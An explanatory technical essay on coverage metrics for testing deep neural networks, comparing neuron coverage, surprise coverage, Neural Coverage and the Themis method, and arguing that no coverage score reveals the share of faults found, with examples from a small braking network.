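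One way to calculate the surprise score is to estimate how densely the data flows of the training inputs lie around that of the new input, and take the negative logarithm of that density. Another is to divide one distance by another. Suppose the network calls a new photograph a cat. Let a be the distance from its data flow to that of the nearest training input that the network also calls a cat, and let b be the distance from that training input's data flow to the nearest one in any other class. The score is a/b, so if a is 3 and b is 6, it is 0.5.

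Surprise has no natural maximum, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo state outright that there is no finite set of targets to cover. To get a percentage, the tester picks an upper bound U and divides the range from 0 to U into n buckets:

surprise coverage = (buckets that contain the surprise score of at least one test) / n

Suppose three tests have surprise scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.7. With an upper bound of U = 2 and four buckets, they reach three buckets, so the coverage score is 75%. With U = 10 and ten buckets, 0.3 and 0.8 fall into the same bucket, and the score is 20%. Kim, Feldt and Yoo defend the upper bound by arguing that extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. This is a reasonable argument for having a bound, but it doesn't determine where to set it.

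Input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa published in 2023, defines its cells from the inputs alone. As Kim and colleagues describe it, a separate network called a variational autoencoder compresses each input into a few numbers, its latent features. The metric measures how many combinations of latent features the tests cover, so the denominator is the total number of combinations. For example, 8 features, each divided into 5 ranges, give 28 ways to pick two features and 25 combinations of ranges for each pair, which makes 700 cells. Taking three features at a time makes 7,000. Since the cells don't depend on the network under test, a test set gets the same score on the faulty braking network as on the repaired one.

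### Cells are not faults

Usman and colleagues' results for LeNet-5 show how far these choices move the score of a real test set:

| Metric | Cells | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 258 | 96.12% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 258 | 67.05% |
| 10-multisection coverage | 2,580 | 90.7% |
| 1,000-multisection coverage | 258,000 | 59.1% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 258 | 1.16% |
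| Boundary coverage | 516 | 0.58% |

All six scores describe the same network and the same 10,000 images, of which it misclassified roughly 720. Even the number of neurons depends on which layers are counted. Pei and colleagues counted 268, but Usman and colleagues leave out the ten in the final layer. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 increases the number of sections reached from about 2,340 to about 152,000, but lowers the score because the total number of sections, which is the denominator, grows faster.

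One cell can contain both right and wrong behaviour. With k = 2, the lower section of h1 in the braking network runs from 0 to 1, and tests B and C both fall in it. A tester who ran only B would get full credit for the section and miss the failure that C exposes. This is why tests A, B and C can reach every section with k = 2 while finding one failing input out of 833. A test can also expose a new failure without reaching a new cell. The formulas therefore don't guarantee that higher scores go with finding more faults, and experiments are needed to show whether they tend to.

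### Cells that no input can reach

Some cells are infeasible, like the branch for passengers who are both under 12 and over 60. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero, so if its recorded range starts at zero, no input can reach its lower boundary cell. This may explain why boundary coverage is exactly half of strong neuron activation coverage in the bottom rows of the LeNet-5 table, which is consistent with three neurons going above their range and none going below.

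Narrow sections also create infeasible cells. With sensors that report two decimal places, h1 can take only 201 values, h2 101 and out 301. At k = 1,000, a tester who ran all 10,201 possible inputs would therefore reach 603 of the 3,000 sections. The score would be 20.1% even though the tester had found every failing input.

Path coverage has a similar problem in small layers. In a layer of six neurons, the similarity between two paths is a fraction whose denominator is at most 6. Only 12 such fractions are greater than 0 and at most 1, so at least 188 of the layer's 200 buckets must stay empty.

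Repairing a network can also make a cell infeasible. One repair of the braking network sets h2's weight in the final neuron to zero. Afterwards, h2 cannot affect the output, so no two tests can cover the pair of h2 and out. The highest possible sign-sign score falls from 100% to 50%, although the network's output now matches the instructor's everywhere.

In larger networks it is often unclear whether a cell is infeasible or just hard to reach. Pei and colleagues timed how long their tool took to reach 100% neuron coverage. Some neurons were very hard to activate in fully connected layers, where each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer, so they left those layers out of the count for the networks that read digits, recognise objects and steer cars. The 100% reported for these networks therefore covers only neurons in the other layers. Usman and colleagues describe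 a neuron that no test covered, and conclude that either the network doesn't need it or the tests are inadequate.

A tester who somehow identified every infeasible cell would have a fairer score, but the denominator would still be a number of cells.

### Neural Coverage: a score without cells

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to cells altogether. A neuron's output varies continuously, so cutting it into "on" and "off" throws information away. A neuron below the threshold can still influence the result, whereas a line of code that doesn't run usually does nothing. Neurons in a layer also tend to rise and fall together, so treating each one as a separate unit is misleading. Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a better criterion. It should:

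1. describe the continuous output of neurons precisely
2. capture correlations between neurons
3. analyse how the outputs in a layer are distributed
4. take account of density, meaning which outputs are common and which are rare
5. be able to use knowledge from the training data
6. allow calculation with matrices, which graphics processors handle quickly
7. be cheap to update when new tests arrive
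8. need no settings from the tester

They judged that none of twelve earlier criteria met all eight, and designed Neural Coverage (NLC) to do so. It measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread over the test set. For two neurons i and j with outputs o_i and o_j, the covariance is

cov(i, j) = E[(o_i − E[o_i]) × (o_j − E[o_j])]

where E is the average over all tests. It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons, Yuan and colleagues add up the sizes of all m × m covariances, ignoring minus signs, and divide by m × m. They then add up the layers:

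NLC = sum over layers of (1/m²) × (sum over i and j of |cov(i, j)|)

For tests A, B and C, the variance of h1 is 0.30, that of h2 is 0.08, and their covariance is −0.15, which counts twice. The first layer contributes (0.30 + 0.08 + 2 × 0.15) / 4 = 0.17. The final layer has only one neuron, with a variance of 0.67, so NLC is 0.17 + 0.67 = 0.84.

Dividing by m² adjusts for the size of the layer, but the resulting score isn't a fraction of any total and has no upper limit. Yuan and colleagues measured the gain in NLC from the CIFAR-10 test images over the training data for three image classifiers. The gain was 1.03 for ResNet50, 403.95 for VGG16 and 0.61 for MobileNet-V2. You can't tell from these numbers which network has been tested most thoroughly.

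### The critique by Kim and colleagues

In January 2026, Kim and colleagues found that NLC lacks all three properties they require of a coverage score: monotonicity, order independence and boundedness. Two of the researchers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped design surprise coverage.

A coverage score f is monotonic if adding tests never lowers it, that is, if f(X) ≤ f(Y) whenever Y contains every test in X. All the metrics with fixed cells are monotonic, because a cell stays covered once a test has reached it. Variance is not monotonic. In Kim and colleagues' example, two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

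The same thing happens in the braking network with a useful test. At speed 0.4 and gap 0.7, the car should brake but doesn't. Adding this test to A, B and C exposes a second failing input but lowers NLC from 0.84 to 0.64.

Yuan and colleagues knew that adding a test can lower the variance, so they update the score only when a new test would raise it. Kim and colleagues reply that the same tests can then score differently depending on their order. If +10 and −10 come first, the variance reaches 100 and the rule discards +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and it rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added.

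To measure this effect in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The lowest NLC was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet, a larger image collection. These gaps are far smaller than the one in the example with four tests, but they are still a problem for a developer comparing two test sets whose scores differ by a few per cent. Fixing the order would make the score repeatable, but it would not make that order the right one.

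NLC also has no general upper bound that a tester could look up, although a maximum must exist for a given network and a limited range of inputs. For the braking network, the maximum can be calculated and is about 2.81. Two tests reach it, one with speed 1 and gap 0 and the other with speed 0 and gap 1. The network handles both correctly, so a tester who ran only these two tests would get the highest possible score without finding any of the 833 failing inputs.

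Kim and colleagues also question whether NLC should add up covariances, because the sum loses information about which neurons vary together. They give two tables of covariances for three neurons, each neuron with a variance of 4. In the first table, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third, each pair with a covariance of 1. In the second table, only the first and third neurons vary together, with a covariance of 2. The entries of each table add up to 16, but the determinant, a standard measure of the volume over which the outputs spread, is 56 for the first table and 48 for the second. Kim and colleagues recommend the determinant as a better summary, but concede that it would not fix NLC's basic problems.

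Adding up the layers' scores causes a similar loss. In every network and dataset that Kim and colleagues tested, the last layer supplied over 89% of NLC, and in the braking example it supplies 80%. Yuan and colleagues had set out to represent all layers, though one could defend the last layer's large share because later layers tend to capture more meaningful features. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting a separate score for each layer.

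The remaining dispute concerns the evidence that NLC works. Yuan and colleagues could not compare scores with the true coverage, which they call inaccessible because the number of possible inputs is infinite. Instead, they ranked test sets in advance and checked whether each metric reproduced the ranking. For example, they ranked the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images above a set of 1,000 of those images altered with adversarial perturbations too weak to change the network's predictions. Of the metrics they compared, only NLC always reproduced this ranking.

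Kim and colleagues doubt that the ranking is right. Even a perturbation that changes no prediction moves an image closer to the boundary between two classes, where a faulty version of the network may well give a different answer. Of 101 mutants (copies of a CIFAR-10 model with planted faults), the original test images detected 44 and a perturbed set detected 46. This difference is too small to show that perturbed images are better tests, but it casts doubt on a ranking that Yuan and colleagues treated as ground truth. If the ranking is unreliable, NLC's agreement with it is weak evidence for NLC.

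Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to a ranking by diversity that places the original images above thousands of noisy copies of 100 of them. A person would see the copies as near-duplicates, but when Kim and colleagues compared average patterns of neuron activity, copies of 100 randomly chosen images came close to matching the full test set.

### Arbitrary cells or no denominator

Yuan and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism in their paper. They argue that network coverage is not simply analogous to code coverage, where a statement either runs or doesn't. A score of 100% on a metric with cells can mislead developers into thinking that testing has explored all behaviour. The CIFAR-10 training images alone give ResNet50 a neuron coverage of 100% at a threshold of 0.2, after which the metric cannot guide further tests. Yuan and colleagues therefore don't try to define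 a maximum for NLC, and advise developers to raise it as high as they can.

This advice works well for generating tests. When Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide the mutation of CIFAR-10 images, ResNet50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 results, compared with 4,730 for random mutation. Kim and colleagues call that experiment properly designed. But a developer can't use the advice to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that exploration is nearly complete when the variance levels off or starts to fall. Kim and colleagues' example counts against this, because outputs of +10 and −10 already give a variance of 100, and testing anything in between lowers it.

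Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to two of the eight requirements, that a metric describe continuous outputs precisely and that it have no settings. A percentage needs a finite number of goals, and a continuous range has none until somebody divides it into cells. The tester can therefore have either a percentage of more or less arbitrary cells or a score that respects continuous outputs but has no usable denominator. Kim and colleagues leave open a partial solution, which is to measure volume, such as the size of the region that the tests' outputs span. Such a measure could at least be monotonic and independent of order, but it might take a lot of computation and still couldn't be read intuitively as a percentage.

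Surprise coverage has been reported both as a percentage and as a count. Surprise scores have no upper limit, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose an upper bound and a number of buckets, and reported the percentage of buckets that the tests reached. Yuan and colleagues, who found these two settings hard to tune separately, set only the bucket width and counted the buckets reached. With ResNet50, the density version of surprise and buckets 1 wide, the CIFAR-10 test images reached 196 buckets that the training data had not reached. The count fell to 44 with buckets 10 wide and to 7 with buckets 100 wide.

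## Why a coverage score is not the share of faults found

The tester who has found 100 faults can calculate any of these coverage scores and still not know what share of the network's faults that is. The obstacle is the total. The argument that it is unknown has five steps:

1. The score that testers want is the number of fault-inducing data flows that their tests have explored, divided by the number of all fault-inducing data flows in the network.
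2. Testers can count the numerator by running the tests and applying the oracle to each output.
3. The denominator also includes data flows from inputs that nobody has run.
4. To learn whether an untried input induces a fault, someone has to run it and judge the output, or else prove what the network does with it and whether that is right.
5. For most networks there are far too many inputs to run, and nobody has a proof that covers them all.

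The tester therefore knows the numerator but not the denominator.

Step 5 does not apply to the braking network, because it has so few possible inputs (10,201 at two decimal places) that anyone can check them all against the instructor's rule. A network that reads handwritten digits is much harder to check. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with 256 possible shades of grey each, which allows 256^784 images, or about 10^1888. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27. Leaving out meaningless images hardly helps, because about 10^888 would remain even if only one image in 10^1000 looked like a digit. Even a single image has up to 3^784 versions, or about 10^374, if each pixel may only stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker.

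A proof could cover all these versions at once without running them. But it needs an exact statement of the right output, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a 7. Proofs about image networks therefore tend to concern narrower properties, such as whether any small change to a particular image alters the output.

Judging outputs can also be harder than producing them. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hospital that wants to check a network on its own patients' scans. The hospital can collect plenty of scans, but finding out whether one shows a malignant tumour may take a biopsy. If it has run the network on 10,000 scans and has labels for 500, it can count faults for the numerator only among those 500.

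Ordinary software has the same gap. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, write that "the number of unfound faults in a program is unknowable", and that developers therefore use proxies such as code coverage. A tester with 60% branch coverage still doesn't know what share of the faults has been found.

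### Infinite, too large to count, or undefined

The number of data flows is enormous but finite, although Huang and colleagues call it infinite. Each input produces one data flow, so a network that reads MNIST images cannot have more data flows than there are possible images, about 10^1888.

If the total were infinite, any finite test set would have found a share of zero, and further testing could never raise it. Testers would have to measure probability or volume instead of counting, as one might measure the area of the braking network's wedge. If the total is finite, the share can rise above zero, but it may be too small to be useful. A million failing inputs out of 10^300 is practically zero. Coarser units, such as failure clusters, might reduce the total to hundreds, but testers still can't count the clusters that no test has hit.

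The total can also be undefined. Most of the 10^1888 images look like static, and no digit is the right answer for them. This problem comes up in practice. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined images from DeepXplore and DeepTest, two test generators that use neuron coverage. Many driving scenes had become completely white but kept their original labels. Nobody could tell from a white image which way to steer, so it is unclear whether a "wrong" steering angle there is a fault.

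Li and colleagues go further and argue that a trained network has no universal oracle, because its performance is meaningful only in the setting where people use it. A tester can make the total definite by choosing which inputs count, who judges them and what the unit is, but the total is then usually too large to find by counting.

### Different totals with the same test results

Test results can't determine the total, because networks with very different totals can produce the same results. The faulty braking network and the repaired version, in which h2 has a weight of 0 in the final neuron, both correctly brake on test A (speed 0.8, gap 0.4) and correctly don't brake on test B (speed 0.2, gap 0.9). The highest outputs of the three neurons over these two tests are also the same in both networks (1.2, 0.7 and 1.2), so neuron coverage is identical at every threshold from 0 upwards. But the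 faulty network has 833 failing inputs and the repaired version has none.

More tests help only with faults that are common enough to turn up. Suppose that one random input in a million falls in a certain failing region. The probability that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

which is 99% for 10,000 tests. The tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of hitting the region once.

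Now suppose the network has 100 common faults, each of which one random test in 1,000 exposes. It may also have some rare faults, with a combined probability of one in a million:

| Rare faults | Probability of each | Chance that 10,000 tests find the 100 common faults and nothing else | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 99.5% | 100% |
| 1 | one in a million | 98.6% | 99% |
| 10,000 | one in 10 billion | 98.6% | 1% |
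| 1,000,000 | one in a trillion | 98.6% | 0.01% |

In all four cases, the tester almost certainly sees the same 100 faults. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values predict the same data. An unlimited number of tests would eventually distinguish these four networks, but no feasible number would. However many tests are run, some faults could be rare enough to escape them.

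The test results put a rough upper limit on the probability of a failure from an undiscovered fault, but not on the number of those faults. If the undiscovered faults had a combined 3 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure in each test, then 10,000 tests would have had a 95% chance of exposing at least one of them.

Faults this rare matter for some uses and not for others. If the faults have a combined probability of one in a million per image, a fleet of cars that processes a billion images would fail about 1,000 times because of them. An attacker might also look for such faults on purpose.

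### When coverage of cells could track faults

A coverage score might still track the share of faults found, even if nobody knows the total. Li and colleagues attribute the value of coverage in ordinary testing to two properties. First, inputs that reach the same part of a program are homogeneous: either all of them cause an error or none does. Second, high coverage makes the tests diverse, so they include unusual cases that may trigger rare errors.

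Suppose a metric has 1,000 cells, of which 50 contain failing inputs. The tests reach 900 cells, with one test in each, so coverage is 90%. If the cells are homogeneous, each test shows whether its whole cell fails, and 100% coverage would mean that the tests had found every failing cell. At 90%, the share found depends on how hard the failing cells are to reach. If they are as easy to reach as the others, the tests will have found about 45 of the 50, or 90%. If they are the hardest to reach, all 50 may be among the 100 cells that the tests missed, in which case the tests have found none.

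Without homogeneity, the link between coverage and the share of faults found is even weaker. If only 1% of the inputs in each failing cell fail, a tester who runs one test in each of 45 of the 50 failing cells will expose a failure in 0.45 of them on average. Coverage is 90%, but the expected share found is 0.9%. Coverage matches the share of faults found if cells behave uniformly and failing cells are no harder to reach than the rest.

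There are reasons to doubt both conditions in neural networks. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network gets it wrong. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a short paper by four of the same researchers, reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage metrics define, while natural samples are very sparse there. A cell of that space that contains a correctly classified image may therefore contain adversarial examples too.

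*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises their argument that the metrics may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for misclassified natural ones. A metric is too coarse if one cell contains both correct and incorrect behaviour, and too fine if natural errors are so rare that a test in a new cell seldom exposes one.

Failing behaviour may also lie outside the cells. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) suggests that a test set may get high neuron coverage because it shares the training set's biases. If a driving network never saw snow in training, it may have no neurons that respond specifically to snow. A tester could then cover every neuron without using a photograph of snow. The paper concludes that better coverage metrics would not necessarily give better safety guarantees.

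Cells don't have to be perfectly homogeneous to be useful for a more modest purpose, which is estimating how often a network fails. Let H be 1 if the network is right on a random input and 0 if it is wrong, and let Z be the cell that the input falls in. Li and colleagues' analysis of operational testing uses a standard identity:

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z])

The left side is the total variance, which determines how many labelled tests an accurate estimate needs. The first term on the right is the variation within cells, and the second is the variation between them. A tester who fixes the number of tests from each cell in proportion to how common the cell is removes the variation between cells from the estimate.

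For example, if two equally common cells have error rates of 0% and 20%, the total variance is 0.09, of which 0.08 is within cells and 0.01 is between them. Knowing the cells therefore saves about a ninth of the tests. If one cell contained all the failures and nothing else, the variance within cells would be zero.

Li and colleagues used the activations in a network's last hidden layer as Z, with a sampling method that could handle so many values. They needed about half as many labelled inputs as random sampling would for the same precision. Using surprise scores as Z did not help. The activations therefore carry information about where a network fails, but the method estimates the network's accuracy, not its number of faults.

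### Experiments with adversarial inputs

Researchers have tested whether coverage is related to faults by comparing the coverage of many test sets with the failures they expose. They usually measure the relationship with the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two quantities rise together in a straight line, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Even a correlation of 1 would not show how many faults the network has in total. If three test sets cover 50%, 60% and 70% of cells and find 10, 12 and 14 faults, the correlation is 1 whether the network has 20 faults or 20,000.

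Early results were encouraging. DeepGauge reports some evidence that adding adversarial examples to a test set tends to raise most of its metrics. Kim and colleagues report that many metrics give sets of adversarial images higher scores than an ordinary test set. But Li and colleagues suggest that coverage-guided testing succeeded because its search was looking for adversarial examples, which it would probably have found whether or not coverage was high.

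Harel-Canada and colleagues investigated neuron coverage by pushing it up on purpose. They used eight networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer cars, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Pick 100 images at random, with each class equally represented.
2. Alter the images with one of two attack methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the most damaging change that keeps every pixel within a set limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for a small change that still causes an error.
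3. Add a term to the attack that rewards even activity across the neurons in a layer, which wakes up inactive neurons and so raises coverage. Repeat with different strengths and other settings, which gave 2,095 test sets in total.
4. For each network, attack and coverage threshold, calculate the correlation between neuron coverage and the attack success rate, which is the share of altered images that the network gets wrong.

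Harel-Canada and colleagues tested 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. They called a correlation strong if its magnitude was at least 0.7, and only 2 of the 64 combinations had a strong positive correlation. Both values, 0.76 and 0.75, came from a ten-layer digit-reading network under the CW attack. Thirty-three correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.83. No correlation could be calculated for eight combinations, apparently because the attack success rate never varied.

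Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation between neuron coverage and detected defects, which fits their data better than their abstract's conclusion that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Averaged over the networks, the correlation lay between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. Some of the negative correlations may also come from how the researchers made the test sets, because the term that raises coverage makes the attack less effective. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% when the term was strongest. The researchers don't claim that coverage is useless.

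In another of their experiments, coverage rose while the tests became less varied. They took 300 digit images that the network read correctly, 30 of each digit, and altered them to increase neuron coverage. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, but 45% of the network's answers were now "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to push the network towards reading every image as an 8. *NCCR* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three small digit-reading networks. Images of the same digit activated similar neurons, typical coverage differed between digits, and coverage never came close to 100%. The paper calls it unreasonable to increase neuron coverage blindly.

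Harel-Canada and colleagues also give a simplified example of why high coverage can be a poor goal. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single photograph with both a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons. Adding a photograph of a stop sign on an empty road would not raise the coverage score, so a generator that only maximises coverage may never produce one. Neuron coverage can reach 100% with just one of the 2^n possible on-off patterns of n neurons.

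### Experiments with natural inputs

Kim and colleagues warn that a tester who concentrates on adversarial images may miss failures on tricky but ordinary inputs. The evidence for coverage is weaker for ordinary inputs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) quotes Li and colleagues, whose initial experiments with natural inputs found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in a test set.

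Aghababaeyan and colleagues got a similar result in preliminary experiments, where the misclassification rate had no significant correlation with coverage. They suspected that near-duplicates were distorting the comparison, since a test set may contain many images that fail for the same reason, and therefore counted failure clusters. But coverage did not correlate with the number of clusters a test set hit, either.

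Aghababaeyan and colleagues got a better result with the diversity of the images, which correlated positively with the number of faults, so the fault count was evidently not too noisy to correlate with anything. They described each image with a list of features from VGG-16. Their measure, geometric diversity, is the squared volume that these lists span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. For the more similar pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.36.

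However, the comparison may favour diversity, because VGG-16 supplied the features both for measuring diversity and for sorting failures into clusters. A test set widely spread in those features will tend to include failures from more clusters, whereas coverage is computed from a different network's activations. A fairer comparison would define the clusters with features that neither measure uses. The negative result for coverage is harder to dismiss, because it agrees with the experiments that counted misclassified images without clustering.

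Yan and colleagues (2020, revised 2023) viewed coverage more favourably. They found that structural and non-structural coverage metrics complement each other in testing, and they identified practical situations for using them.

Even a negative correlation, like those Harel-Canada and colleagues found for some networks, does not necessarily mean the tests are flawed. Kim and colleagues point out that a test set that reveals faults well may have lower coverage if it concentrates on edge cases. A hundred photographs of road signs at dusk might expose more failures than a hundred photographs of assorted streets while activating fewer neurons, and a developer who chose between them by coverage would then pick the set that exposes fewer failures.

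Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied 100 networks with 25 metrics of coverage, robustness, attack and defence, and found that improving coverage does not help improve robustness. The coverage metrics correlated with each other, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, so agreement between two of them is not good evidence that either tracks faults. Robustness is not the same as having few faults, so the 2019 study bears less directly on the share of faults found than studies that counted failures.

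*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* disputes the negative findings, describing its own results as clearly falsifying Li and colleagues' initial experiments. Its metric measures coverage of combinations of values in the data, not neuron activity. The paper argues that this is a fair rebuttal because the data amount to the network's input layer. But coverage of the inputs could track errors even if coverage of the neurons inside the network did not, so both results may be correct.

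### How low correlations can mislead

A low correlation can also hide a real relationship. Chen and colleagues analysed experiments on ordinary software in which researchers draw many test sets of the same size at random and record only whether each one detects a particular fault. Let p be the probability that a test set detects the fault. If the adequacy scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the highest possible correlation is

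r_max = exp(−z² / 2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the point that a share p of a standard normal distribution lies above. The maximum is about 0.8 when p is 50% and 0.58 when p is 10% or 90%, and it approaches zero as detection becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible.

In one case studied by Chen and colleagues, 23 of 6,068 tests detected the fault. A random tenth of the tests detected it 91% of the time, and the highest possible correlation was 0.56. Under the usual labels, even the closest possible relationship would count as moderate. They also object that developers don't pick tests at random or aim for a fixed number of them. Across 231 real faults in Java programs, test sets with higher code coverage detected faults more often, but they were also larger.

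This ceiling doesn't apply directly to the 64 correlations for neuron coverage, because an attack success rate can take many values between 0% and 100%. But a related problem is that the attack succeeded on every image in about 23% of Harel-Canada and colleagues' test sets, and a success rate that hardly varies cannot show much of a relationship with coverage. The experiments are therefore good evidence that coverage is an unreliable guide to faults across networks and attacks, but weaker evidence that coverage is unrelated to faults.

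### Where the phrase "open challenge" comes from

Huang and colleagues write that "proposing an accurate test coverage metric is an open challenge" because the actual number of fault-inducing data flows is unknown. They cite the paper by Harel-Canada and colleagues and the short paper by Li and colleagues for this.

Harel-Canada and colleagues provide evidence that neuron coverage is a poor guide to failures, but they don't argue that the total number of fault-inducing behaviours is unknown. The only "open issue" they mention, which they attribute to early research, is how to choose the activation threshold. They instead explain the poor results by noting that neurons in a layer work together and that one neuron may respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars, so a single neuron may be the wrong unit to count.

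In their abstract, Li and colleagues blame "fundamental differences between neural networks and human written programs" and don't mention an unknown total either. Huang and colleagues therefore appear to have made the link between the unknown total and the lack of an accurate metric themselves. Their diagnosis is reasonable, but it is supported by the inputs that nobody has run, not by the correlations. Poor correlations are evidence against particular metrics. A better metric might avoid them, but its users would still need some way to find the total.

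## Inferring coverage from how neurons respond to noise: the Themis method

Themis is the most direct attempt to calculate, without first finding the total, what share of fault-inducing data flows tests have explored. Huang and colleagues presented the system at a software reliability conference in October 2024. It adds noise to a network's inputs, records how much each neuron's activation changes, and keeps testing until a statistical summary of the changes stabilises. Huang and colleagues argue that the tests have by then explored all fault-inducing data flows with 95% probability. If they are right, a tester who has found 100 faults and reached 100% on the Themis metric can expect few others to remain.

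### What Themis records as a fault

Themis adds noise E to each input I, such as raindrops to a photograph of a road. The strength θ of the noise, here the size of the raindrops, can vary. Themis counts every noise-sensitive input as a fault, so it needs no labels but misses failures that persist under the noise.

Themis can also count a correct answer as a fault. In test C, the braking network fails to brake at speed 0.5 and gap 0.9. If noise raises the speed reading to 0.61, the network brakes, as the driving instructor wants, but Themis would record a fault because the output changed.

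To find such changes, Huang and colleagues rely on the observation that fault-inducing data flows tend to be sensitive to noise. They define the sensitivity of a data flow as the total change over all n neurons:

sensitivity = sum over i from 1 to n of |N_i(I + E(θ)) − N_i(I)|

where N_i is the activation of neuron i.

### The three phases

Themis repeats three phases until coverage reaches the tester's target:

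1. Run the network on each clean input and on a noisy version of it. Record the change in every neuron's activation, and report a fault if the two outputs differ.
2. Take a sample of neurons and fit a normal distribution to each one's changes, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). This technique draws a long sequence of random values, each a step away from the last, that together approximate an unknown distribution. Count the neuron as covered if the Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE), a measure of the error in that approximation, is 0.0.
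3. If coverage is too low, adjust the noise by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly moving θ a little in the direction that increases a chosen quantity. Here the quantity is the total change in the uncovered neurons. Then return to phase 1 with the new noisy inputs.

Huang and colleagues call the resulting score sensitivity convergence coverage:

coverage = (sampled neurons with an MCSE of 0.0) / (sampled neurons)

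In the Themis paper's example, six of twelve neurons have an MCSE of 0.0, so coverage is 50%. The denominator is the number of neurons, as in neuron coverage. The new claim is that a score of 100% implies that the tests have explored the fault-inducing data flows.

Fitting a distribution to every neuron would take too long in a large network, so Themis samples 1,000. It sorts the neurons by the variance of their changes and picks them at even intervals down the list. Huang and colleagues reason that neurons with more variable changes need more data before the fit settles, so an even spread of variances should represent the whole network. Testing ResNet56, an image classifier with 532,490 neurons by their count, took 241 seconds with sampling and 18,036 seconds (about five hours) without it.

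Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate what share of neurons are covered, since a random sample of 1,000 is usually accurate to within about three percentage points. But even if all 1,000 are covered, up to about 0.3% of the network's neurons may be uncovered, which is about 1,600 neurons in ResNet56.

### The argument for 95%

The step from covered neurons to explored faults depends on a theoretical argument:

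1. A neural network behaves like an ordinary differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes continuously.
2. When the input to such an equation contains random noise, the resulting changes often follow a normal distribution.
3. The changes in each neuron's activation therefore follow a normal distribution too.
4. This distribution includes the changes that occur in fault-inducing data flows. Once the tests have identified the distribution, they have also identified those data flows.
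5. The measured changes might happen to fit a normal distribution other than the neuron's true one. The claim is therefore only probabilistic, and its probability is the confidence level used for the fit, 95% by default.

### Are the changes normal?

There is some basis for expecting normal changes, because a smooth network responds almost linearly to weak noise, and normal noise stays normal when it passes through a linear function. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, added normal noise to the activations of an untrained network with four layers of 256 neurons. The noise that accumulated in each layer was close to normal. When they multiplied the activations by noise instead, the accumulated noise beyond the input layer had heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution.

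ReLU also distorts the distribution, because it turns negative numbers into zero. Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, work out what happens to normal noise when it passes through ReLU. The output is close to normal only if the input's mean is more than about three standard deviations above zero. If the mean is equally far below zero, the output is almost always zero.

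Neuron h1 in the braking network falls between these cases. On test C, the value entering its ReLU is 0.1. Suppose the speed reading has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which h1 doubles to 0.2. The value then falls below zero 31% of the time, and each time the activation drops by exactly 0.1 to zero, the lowest value a ReLU can output. The changes in activation therefore don't follow a bell curve, which has no lower limit and no single value that accounts for 31% of cases.

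Pooling changes from different inputs, as Themis does, can also make their distribution non-normal. Suppose a neuron's changes are normally distributed around zero for every photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for 90% of photographs and 1 for the other 10%. The pooled changes have a standard deviation of 0.33, and about 1.9% of them are more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.006% for a normal distribution. A tester who assumed the pooled changes were normal would underestimate the number of these extreme changes by a factor of about 300.

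The algorithm printed in the paper adds another problem by storing the absolute value of each change. Even if the changes were normally distributed around zero, their absolute values would not be, because their distribution would peak at zero and have no negative values.

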